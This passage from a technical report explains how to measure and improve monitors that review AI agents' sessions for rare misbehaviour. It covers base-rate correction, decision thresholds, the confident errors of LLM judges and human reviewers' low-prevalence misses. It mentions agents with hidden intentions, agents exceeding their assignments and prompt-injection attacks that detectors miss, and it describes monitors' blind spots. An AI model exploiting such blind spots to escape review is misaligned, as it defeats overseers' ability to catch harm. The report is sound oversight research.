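Those results used the true new base rate, which operators rarely know. Saerens and colleagues also give a way to estimate it without labels. Their method starts with the old base rate, corrects every new score, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate of the base rate. It then corrects the original scores again with that estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much. The scores must be reasonably well calibrated to begin with, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that most classifiers' scores are not.

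The method in Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, works even with uncalibrated scores. It uses the monitor's outputs on labelled test cases to work out which base rate would produce its outputs in deployment. With average scores, the calculation is

estimated base rate = (deployment average − harmless average) / (bad average − harmless average)

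Suppose a monitor's scores average 0.9 on bad test cases and 0.1 on harmless ones, and its average in deployment is 0.14. The estimated base rate is 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. Reading the deployment average as the base rate would give 14%. (The same method works with the share of cases flagged.)

Lipton and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more data and grows when the monitor is poor at separating bad cases from harmless ones. Even a small error is too large when bad cases are very rare. If the harmless average in the example were wrong by 0.001, the estimate would be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is more than ten times a base rate of 0.01%. On artificial data, Saerens and colleagues' method estimated a true base rate of 10% as 14.7% on average. Such methods can reveal that a common kind of misuse has doubled, but they probably can't distinguish 1 bad session in 10,000 from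 1 in 1,000.

### When the case mix changes too

The correction can be badly wrong if the bad or harmless cases have changed as well as the base rate. Suppose the same monitor, again calibrated on a balanced test set, gives a score of 0.95 to 19% of bad test cases and 1% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 1%, the correction turns that score into a 16% probability that the case is bad.

Now suppose more security engineers start using the product. Their harmless questions look like attacks, so another 4% of harmless cases score 0.95 instead of 0.05. Among 100,000 cases, 190 bad ones and 4,950 harmless ones now score 0.95, so the true probability that a case with that score is bad is 3.7%.

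An operator who estimates the base rate from the average score does even worse. The average score for harmless cases has risen from 0.1 to 0.136, but the operator still uses 0.1 and so estimates a base rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 1%. The corrected probability is then 52%.

Correcting scores for a new base rate can fail. *MASH-Bench* (2026) applied classifiers of mass-shooting risk to data from a new source and corrected their scores using the true new base rates. The classifiers still correctly identified none of the cases in the highest risk category. Their scores on the new data contained no useful information about that category, so reweighting them couldn't help.

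The new base rate doesn't determine the new scores either. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows that many adjustments can give scores with the right average. In the example, before the engineers arrived, an operator could multiply every score by the same number to bring the average down to 1%. A score of 0.95 would then become 8.8%, compared with 16% under the label-shift formula, which is correct only if the label-shift assumption holds.

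Tasche also offers a partial check on whether only the base rate has changed. Label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so if a labelled sample from deployment gives a clearly different AUROC, something other than the base rate must have changed. An unchanged AUROC is only weak evidence that nothing else changed, since Shire and Kim found that a model update could multiply the false-positive rate by 15 while barely affecting AUROC.

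Collecting new labels is a safer remedy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that labels many cases automatically, then uses a small sample with true labels to measure and remove the bias from the automatic labels. The method's guarantee against false warnings of a harmful shift doesn't depend on calibrated scores. But if bad cases are rare, a small random sample will contain few or none.

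### Choosing a threshold from costs

With corrected probabilities, an operator can set the threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability that a case is bad is p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

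p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $10,000, the operator should flag any case with a probability above 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%.

This threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, but the matching threshold on the monitor's original scores rises as bad cases become rarer. For a monitor calibrated at a 50% base rate, the operator should flag scores above 0.09 when 1% of cases are bad, above 0.50 when 0.1% are bad, and above 0.91 when 0.01% are bad. An operator who kept using 0.09 at the lower base rates would flag many cases that weren't worth checking.

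*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that the monitor only needs to be right about which cases are above and below the threshold, so it doesn't have to be calibrated everywhere. If the operator knows only that the base rate is between 0.01% and 0.1%, calibration matters for original scores between 0.50 and 0.91.

### Comparing monitors by net benefit

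Medical researchers use decision-curve analysis to compare tests when false alarms and misses have different costs. They choose a threshold probability t, the lowest probability at which they would act, and calculate

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold sets how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a threshold of 0.1 means accepting nine. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds.

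This comparison uses the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them bad. Monitor A is the one from that example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and monitor B has 60% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The table shows net benefit multiplied by a million, so the unit is one bad session caught.

| False alarms worth accepting per bad session caught | Threshold probability | Monitor A | Monitor B |
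| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 999 | 0.1% | 80 | 59 |
| 199 | 0.5% | 40 | 55 |
| 99 | 1% | −11 | 50 |

Monitor A catches 30 more bad sessions and raises about 9,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if catching one more bad session is worth at least 300 false alarms. If the base rate rose to 1 in 1,000, monitor A would be better even in the bottom row, by 799 to 590.

A negative net benefit means the operator would be better off with no monitor. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that net benefit is positive exactly when precision is above the threshold probability. Monitor A's precision is 0.9%, just below the 1% threshold in the bottom row.

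Researchers also compare a test with treating everyone. In *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026), a model for detecting a heart-valve defect did better than treating everyone only at thresholds above about 0.23, partly because the defect was common in the study. For a monitor, the equivalent of treating everyone is flagging every session, which is almost never sensible when 1 session in 10,000 is bad.

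Net benefit is accurate only if it is calculated with an accurate base rate. On a balanced benchmark, testers should replace the shares of true and false positives in the formula with π × recall and (1 − π) × false-positive rate, where π is the base rate they expect in deployment. Flores and colleagues propose averaging performance over a range of plausible base rates when the exact one is unknown.

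### Confident errors by language-model judges

Companies could save reviewers' time by accepting a judge's confident verdicts and sending only the uncertain ones to people. This works well if most errors have low confidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models that looked for false or inconsistent statements in 9,852 cases. Five were decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general language model asked to estimate its own probabilities.

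| Judge | Verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 | Share of its errors among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 47% |
| Clef | 25% | 10% |

Both GPT-6 models made more errors in the highest confidence bin than in any other. If reviewers checked only GPT-6 Sol's verdicts with confidence below 0.9, they would read 12% of its verdicts and could correct at most 31% of its errors. This is better than checking 12% at random, because these verdicts were about three times as likely to be wrong as the rest.

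Clef looks much safer when judges are compared by their confident errors, but it is rarely confident, so reviewers would have to read 75% of its verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns about this trade-off.

A preregistered study, *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), tested such a plan with a target of at most 10% errors among accepted decisions. The system accepted all but the least confident 33% of decisions, and 14% of the accepted decisions were wrong. Its confidence still predicted which decisions were correct much better than chance. In one security incident, it gave the wrong severity with a confidence of 1.0, although the reference labels were unanimous.

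Checking that accepted verdicts are accurate enough takes labelled data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an operator needs 179 labelled accepted cases for an 80% chance of certifying 90% accuracy when the true accuracy is 95%. Certifying 50 categories separately takes 450 cases in each, or 13,407 in each if the true accuracy is 91%. For a safety monitor, even a certificate could mean very little, because a monitor that calls everything harmless would easily pass when bad cases are rare.

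When bad sessions are rare, an uncertain score is also a poor reason to choose a session for review. If a monitor was calibrated on a balanced test set, a session that scores 0.5 in deployment is exactly as likely to be bad as an average one. Reviewers who concentrated on scores near 0.5 would find about one bad session in 10,000, no better than picking sessions at random. They should start with the highest scores, including those near 1.

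A monitor can still miss attacks confidently, giving them scores near zero. Biswas tested three prompt injection detectors on several kinds of attack, and the attacks they missed had average scores between 0 and 0.01. Reviewing the uncertain cases or starting with the highest scores would have found almost none of them.

A second judge may not find these errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model that graded answers. The combined verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer in 73 of them. In some of these cases, the reference label may have been wrong and all the judges right, but a company that relied on agreement between judges would have accepted all 73.

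## How human reviewers and language-model judges respond to rare cases

A classifier with a fixed threshold flags the same share of bad cases whether they are common or rare, as long as the kinds of bad cases stay the same. A human reviewer may flag a smaller share when bad cases are rare, because someone who has cleared 200 harmless sessions in a row may want stronger evidence before calling the next one bad, or may stop looking sooner. A language-model judge could also change its verdicts, for example if its instructions state how common bad cases are.

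### Discrimination and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, helps explain why an observer misses more bad cases. It assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer says yes if the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. The observer may miss more bad cases because they have become harder to tell apart from harmless ones, or because the criterion has risen.

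If the evidence from bad cases and from harmless ones follows two bell curves with the same spread, a tester can calculate both quantities from the recall and the false-positive rate:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. Discrimination is measured by d′, the distance between the averages of the two curves. Psychologists call d′ sensitivity, but in medicine that word means recall. The criterion, c, is 0 when it lies midway between the two averages and positive when the observer is reluctant to say yes.

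The table shows a hypothetical reviewer who misses 10% of bad cases on a balanced test, and two ways the same reviewer could miss 32%.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced test | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 68% | 1.9% | 2.56 | 0.8 |
| Worse discrimination | 68% | 32% | 0.96 | 0 |

A stricter criterion can be sensible when bad cases are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the criterion that gives the fewest errors at a 1% base rate is ln(99) / d′, or about 1.8. The reviewer would then be wrong in 0.8% of cases, compared with 10% at a criterion of 0, but would catch only 30% of the bad ones. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0. A company that wants reviewers to find rare disasters therefore has reason to worry if their criterion drifts upwards.

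### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

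Most of the effect comes from the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches with a target in 1% to 30% of trials and searches with a target in 40% to 60%. The criterion was stricter when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These are standard deviations between people, not the units of c in the table above. Discrimination was 0.13 standard deviations worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

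The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the necessary data.

The criterion shifted about 0.97 standard deviations more when observers learned after every trial whether they were right than when they got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "no" answers teaches people to expect another. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials had no clear effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

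In some experiments where people sorted single items into categories without feedback, they began to count more borderline items as targets, rather than fewer, when clear targets became rare. Search tasks have not reliably shown this effect. People who review AI agents' sessions seldom find out that a session they cleared was bad, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much rarity makes these reviewers miss bad sessions.

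Most of the experiments used base rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players may also have had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

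### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the base rate of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

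The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

A stricter criterion may not fully explain the clinic's extra misses. The session's results imply a d′ of about 1.8. At that d′, tightening the criterion enough to lower the false-positive rate from 27% to 20% would raise the miss rate only from 12% to about 17%. The clinic's estimated d′ is about 1.4, so discrimination also seems to have been worse there. But the clinic's false-positive rate comes from only 50 readings, and the true rate could have been as low as 10%, in which case the stricter criterion alone would account for the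 extra misses.

Evans and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of other differences between a clinic and an experiment. They argue that motivation is an unlikely cause, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

One study of radiologists found no low-prevalence effect. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had ten radiologists search lung scans for three kinds of lesion. They missed 1.5% of cancers, which appeared in 2% of scans, and 4.3% of bullae (harmless air pockets), which appeared in 40%. The lesions were easy to see, and half of all scans contained one, so the radiologists often reported a lesion even though cancer was rare. They also knew which lesions mattered. Reviewers who see many minor violations might likewise stay alert to a rare serious one, but a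 study of ten people doing an easy task is weak evidence for that.

### Remedies and their cost in false alarms

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several obvious remedies that failed in experiments: delaying people's answers, showing them half of the image at a time, and telling them which parts they hadn't looked at. Results for having two people search the same image are mixed.

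Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many misses were hasty key presses, which people could catch if they were allowed to correct their last answer. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that other researchers failed to replicate this.

Bursts of frequent targets work better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave people 1,000 baggage scans with a 2% base rate and no feedback, and inserted among them ten blocks of 40 scans with a 50% base rate and feedback. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their discrimination (d′) stayed about the same. Two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of specialists who screen for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved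 discrimination as well. The benefit wears off within a few dozen trials.

Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by mixing in enough extra images with targets to raise the base rate from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read every image, which took about as much work. In their more realistic experiment, people caught more targets and raised more false alarms, but they did not get convincingly better at telling images with targets from images without them.

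Misleading feedback has a similar drawback. Kunar and colleagues told one group of volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses didn't fall.

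Becker and colleagues reduced misses without a detectable rise in false alarms. They had people search for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra trials that always contained a T and gave feedback helped people find more of the Ts in the other 250, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2% in every condition. In a second experiment, people searched for both T and O, and the extra trials helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that people had learned to look towards shapes like that letter. A company that plants known bad sessions in its reviewers' queue may make them better at finding that kind of misbehaviour but do little for other kinds.

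### Telling a language model the base rate

A language-model judge that starts afresh with each case isn't influenced by the 200 harmless ones it has just reviewed. It can take the base rate into account only if someone includes it in the instructions or gives the judge many cases at once. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people's expectations affect a search differently when they come from experience than when they come from instructions.

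Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how stating the base rate affects language models' judgments. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The prompt said that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. By the odds formula in the previous section, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply an ideal observer's odds that a text is AI-written by 16, a shift of ln 16 = 2.77 nats in log odds.

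Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a base model (a raw text predictor) into an assistant. The last column converts the shifts into probabilities that a borderline text is by AI, where "borderline" means the text should get 50% when half of the texts are by AI.

| | Shift in nats | Probability of AI, stated share 20% → 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 20% → 80% |
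| Base models, smallest shift | 0.18 | 48% → 52% |
| Base models, largest shift | 1.40 | 33% → 67% |
| Post-trained OLMo 3 Think | 1.21 | 35% → 65% |
| Other post-trained models, smallest shift | 3.67 | 14% → 86% |
| Other post-trained models, largest shift | 10.93 | 0.4% → 99.6% |

The base models moved only 6% to 51% as far as the ideal observer. After post-training, five of the six moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as the ideal observer, partly because post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities regardless of the base rate in the prompt.

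The shift also depended on the prompt's wording. In the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 nats to 5.61 when the prompt gave the human share before the AI share. Both prompts contained the same information, so an operator can't rely on a stated base rate to move a judge by the right amount.

As with people, the stated base rate mainly changed the criterion. The criterion shifted towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both base rates. Discrimination changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. But the models were bad at the task, and many ranked the texts no better than chance, or even backwards, so a judge with strong evidence might respond differently.

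Adjusting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, isn't a clean way to move the criterion either. Cacioli (2026) tested three language models on factual questions in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* and found that temperature changed discrimination as well as the criterion. The evidence curves also had unequal spreads, so the simple formulas for d′ and c are only approximate for such models.

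### Judges that keep their own standards

Other experiments suggest that judges respond too little to their instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 language models to judge whether prompts were safe. On prompts in four languages, the judges kept their verdict more than 70% of the time when the researchers added an explanation of local terms or events. Keeping it was often reasonable, since many judges probably knew the terms already. On English prompts with slang and events after July 2024, explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06.

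Changing the definition of "unsafe" was a harder test. One new definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information on sensitive subjects as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. Leaving the ordinary definition out of the prompt made little difference to their performance, which suggests they were mostly applying standards learned in training.

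The judges followed the new rules better when the rules didn't mention safety. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of safety labels, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also did well when told that only ball sports were unsafe.

Alloula and colleagues found that judges used new information more when they had less prior knowledge of the subject. This may explain why Laubrock's post-trained models overreacted to an instruction while the safety judges barely reacted. Laubrock's models had little basis for telling who wrote the texts, while safety judges have been trained extensively on what counts as unsafe. A stated base rate might therefore sway a judge on ambiguous sessions but have little effect on sessions that resemble familiar harms.

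Neither experiment tested rare misconduct in agents' logs. Alloula and colleagues didn't vary the base rate, and Laubrock never stated one below 20%. If a judge is told that 1 session in 10,000 is bad, rather than half, it should lower its log-odds that a session is bad by 9.2 nats. If it lowered them by only half that amount, it would give a borderline session a 1% chance of being bad, which is 100 times too high.

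A judge's performance can also depend on how much its instructions reveal about the target. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), judges looked for hidden intentions in language models' behaviour. When the prompt no longer named the kind of intention to look for, the miss rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 22% to 52%, and the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4 rose from 15% to 66%. A test that names the kind of behaviour to look for can therefore make a judge look much better than it will be in deployment, where nobody knows in advance what an agent might do.

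### Testing reviewers on realistic queues

Companies that test their reviewers on samples in which half the sessions are bad may overestimate how many bad sessions those reviewers will catch in a real queue. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, the reviewers' queue holds 10,089 flagged sessions, 90 of them bad. Reviewers would catch 79 of the 90 if they missed 12%, as the radiologists did in the balanced session, but only 63 if they missed 30%, as the radiologists did in the clinic.

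Balanced tests are still useful for choosing reviewers. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search task at base rates of 50% and 10% and scored them by recall minus the false-positive rate. The average score fell from 0.56 to 0.40 at the lower base rate. But students' scores at the two base rates had a correlation of 0.67, so those who did well on the balanced test also tended to do well when targets were rare.

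To measure recall in the real queue, a company can plant known bad sessions without telling reviewers which ones they are, as Evans and colleagues did. Planting ten a day would raise the base rate in the example's queue only from 0.9% to 1.0%. After 30 days, the 300 planted sessions would be enough to measure a recall of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. Planting many more each day would give an answer sooner, but it could make reviewers expect more bad sessions and so catch a larger share of them during the test than after it.

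## How to estimate the base rate with an imperfect monitor

An operator needs the base rate to predict a monitor's precision, but often can estimate it only from the monitor's own flags. In the example of a million sessions a day, the monitor flags about 1% of sessions, although only 0.01% are bad. To estimate the base rate from the flag rate, the operator has to know what share of the flags are correct, which is the precision they wanted to predict.

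An operator can take a base rate from another source, as *PreAct-Bench* did when it took its 8% from studies of chatbot users. The operator can also measure the monitor's error rates on labelled cases and use them to calculate the base rate from the flag rate, or have people review a sample of real sessions.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

If π is the base rate, the monitor's flags consist of correct flags on bad cases and false alarms on harmless ones:

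flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Solving for π gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the earlier calculation for average scores, applied to flags. The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, which is how much higher the flag rate is than it would be if all traffic were harmless.

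Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and 99% specificity flags 1.05% of sessions. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate from the flag rate leaves 0.05%, and dividing that by 89% (recall minus the false-positive rate) gives an estimated base rate of 0.056%, or about 1 in 1,800. If the specificity is 98.95% instead, false alarms account for all the flags and the estimate falls to zero. If it is 99.05%, the estimate doubles to 0.11%. Errors in recall matter much less. A recall of 60% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 0.085%. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 labelled harmless sessions.

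The correction can be large, small or useless, depending on the base rate:

- *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them, and the corrected rate was 26.5%. With 82.5% recall and 94.2% specificity, its misses and false alarms happen to cancel at a base rate of about 25%. At a flag rate of 6%, the same correction would have left well under 1%.
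- In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs. A related correction, based on human review, reduced this to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%).
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Its specificity was 96.8%, so the correction turns any flag rate below 3.2% into zero. That specificity comes from only 94 pairs, and the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

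Because of this sensitivity, *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, reports the corrected rate only as a check on how much the errors of its language-model judge might matter. It reports the violations that a program could verify as a lower bound, then adds the ones the judge found.

### How wide the interval is

Youden's index, J, is recall + specificity − 1, which equals recall minus the false-positive rate. When the base rate rises by one percentage point, the flag rate rises by J percentage points, so the estimator divides by J to undo this. The division also magnifies errors in the measured flag rate. An error of 0.1 percentage points becomes an error of 0.11 points in the estimate when J is 0.89, and 0.5 points when J is 0.2. When J is zero, the monitor flags bad and harmless cases at the same rate, so the flag rate contains no information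 about the base rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language-model judges and give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / J

Here p is the fraction of n deployment cases that the monitor flags, f is its false-positive rate measured on m₀ harmless cases, and r is its recall measured on m₁ bad cases.

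Suppose the operator measured the monitor's 1.05% flag rate on a million sessions, its false-positive rate on 1,000 harmless cases and its recall on 100 bad ones. The 95% interval around the base-rate estimate of 0.056% is about ±0.7 percentage points, more than ten times the estimate. With 100,000 harmless cases, the interval shrinks to ±0.07 points but still includes zero. More bad cases would hardly help, because the last term is multiplied by π², which is tiny. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining labels according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty. For rare misbehaviour, that means labelling mostly harmless cases.

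Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of deployment cases that people have labelled:

estimate = flag rate − (false alarms in sample − misses in sample) / sample size

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, this estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the monitor's flags. In the million-session example, the best weight would be only about 0.009, and using the flags would reduce the variance by less than 1%. The operator would in effect be counting bad cases in the labelled sample, and a sample of 10,000 sessions would contain one on average.

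### Reusing error rates for another model

To save labelling, a company might measure its monitor's error rates on one model's sessions and reuse them for the next model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased if only the base rate differs between the labelled cases and the new ones. Prediction-powered inference can become biased then. But the Rogan–Gladen result assumes that the monitor's true positive rate is the same for both models, and that its false positive rate is too.

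*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

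Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ estimated a 15-point lead, which was in the right direction but the wrong size. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for every model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Sharing error rates between models can be unsafe even when their J values are similar. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

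Small differences can cause similar errors when bad cases are rare. Suppose two models each misbehave in 0.1% of sessions, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions from each. Its false-positive rate is 1% on the old model and 1.5% on the new one, perhaps because the new model runs more unusual commands. An operator who reuses the old error rates will estimate the new model's base rate at 0.66%, more than six times the true rate.

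### When the monitor flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check marked each test conversation as a pass or a fail, and people read the transcripts to find what it had missed. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 fault patterns (faults that recurred across conversations). Pooled over several batches, its catch rate was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

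The language-model judge had detected many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the check did not use the judge's notes or scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule. The low recall therefore describes the whole system and is weak evidence of how well the judge can recognise faults.

When a monitor flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is specificity − 1, which is never above zero, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the recall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without human data, a check that flags nothing puts no bound on the true rate.

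That conclusion is too strong if the operator already knows the recall. To rule out a given base rate with 95% confidence when the monitor flags nothing, the number of cases needed is roughly

3 / (base rate × recall)

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) makes this kind of calculation for AI scanners that search for faulty benchmark tasks. Ruling out a 5% fault rate takes about 75 clean transcripts if human graders catch 80% of faults, and 120 if a scanner catches 50%. Ruling out a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 37,500 clean sessions at 80% recall. The check on the ordering agent caught none of the 23 defects in the batch, so its recall on such defects could be zero. If it is, no number of clean conversations would be enough to rule them out.

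### Errors in the reference labels

All these methods assume that someone's labels are correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million sessions include 100 bad ones. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of the harmless sessions as bad, they add about 1,000 more. The measured base rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

These errors also make measured recall unreliable. Suppose a monitor has a true recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. It flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and 10 of the 1,000 harmless sessions mislabelled as bad, so its measured recall is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. If the monitor and the reviewers find the same harmless sessions suspicious, measured recall will be higher, but only because they share mistakes.

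The social network Pinterest faces this problem when it measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which language models label the samples. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller has a 0.1% false-positive rate, about half of the measured violations are false. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. Its rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. When the measured rate jumps, staff relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

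Rechecking the "bad" labels takes little work because there are few of them, 1,100 out of a million sessions in the example. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, requiring two out of three reviewers to agree would cut the false labels from 1,000 to about 3. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since Dobi and colleagues report that most false positives were borderline cases.

Rechecking the "bad" labels doesn't recover bad cases that reviewers labelled harmless. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. Their overall agreement of 90% hid these misses because most conversations had no defects.

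### Reviewing only the flagged sessions

Companies often have people review only the sessions the monitor flags. This measures precision correctly, but every bad session the reviewers find is one the monitor caught, so recall looks like 100%. Every harmless session they see is a false alarm, so the false-positive rate also looks like 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. A milder form arises when reviewers check some unflagged sessions but analyse the results as if they had checked all of them.

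In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) measured the milder form in simulations of algorithms that search medical records for a disease. On average, ignoring how patients had been chosen for review overstated recall by 13 percentage points and understated specificity by 38 points.

Their remedy is to review all the flagged cases and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then weight the results. If reviewers check 1 in 50 unflagged cases, each miss they find counts as 50. The operator can then calculate

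recall = bad cases flagged / (bad cases flagged + estimated misses)

and the base rate follows from the same two numbers. This avoids the subtraction that makes the Rogan–Gladen estimator so fragile, because people have counted the correct flags directly.

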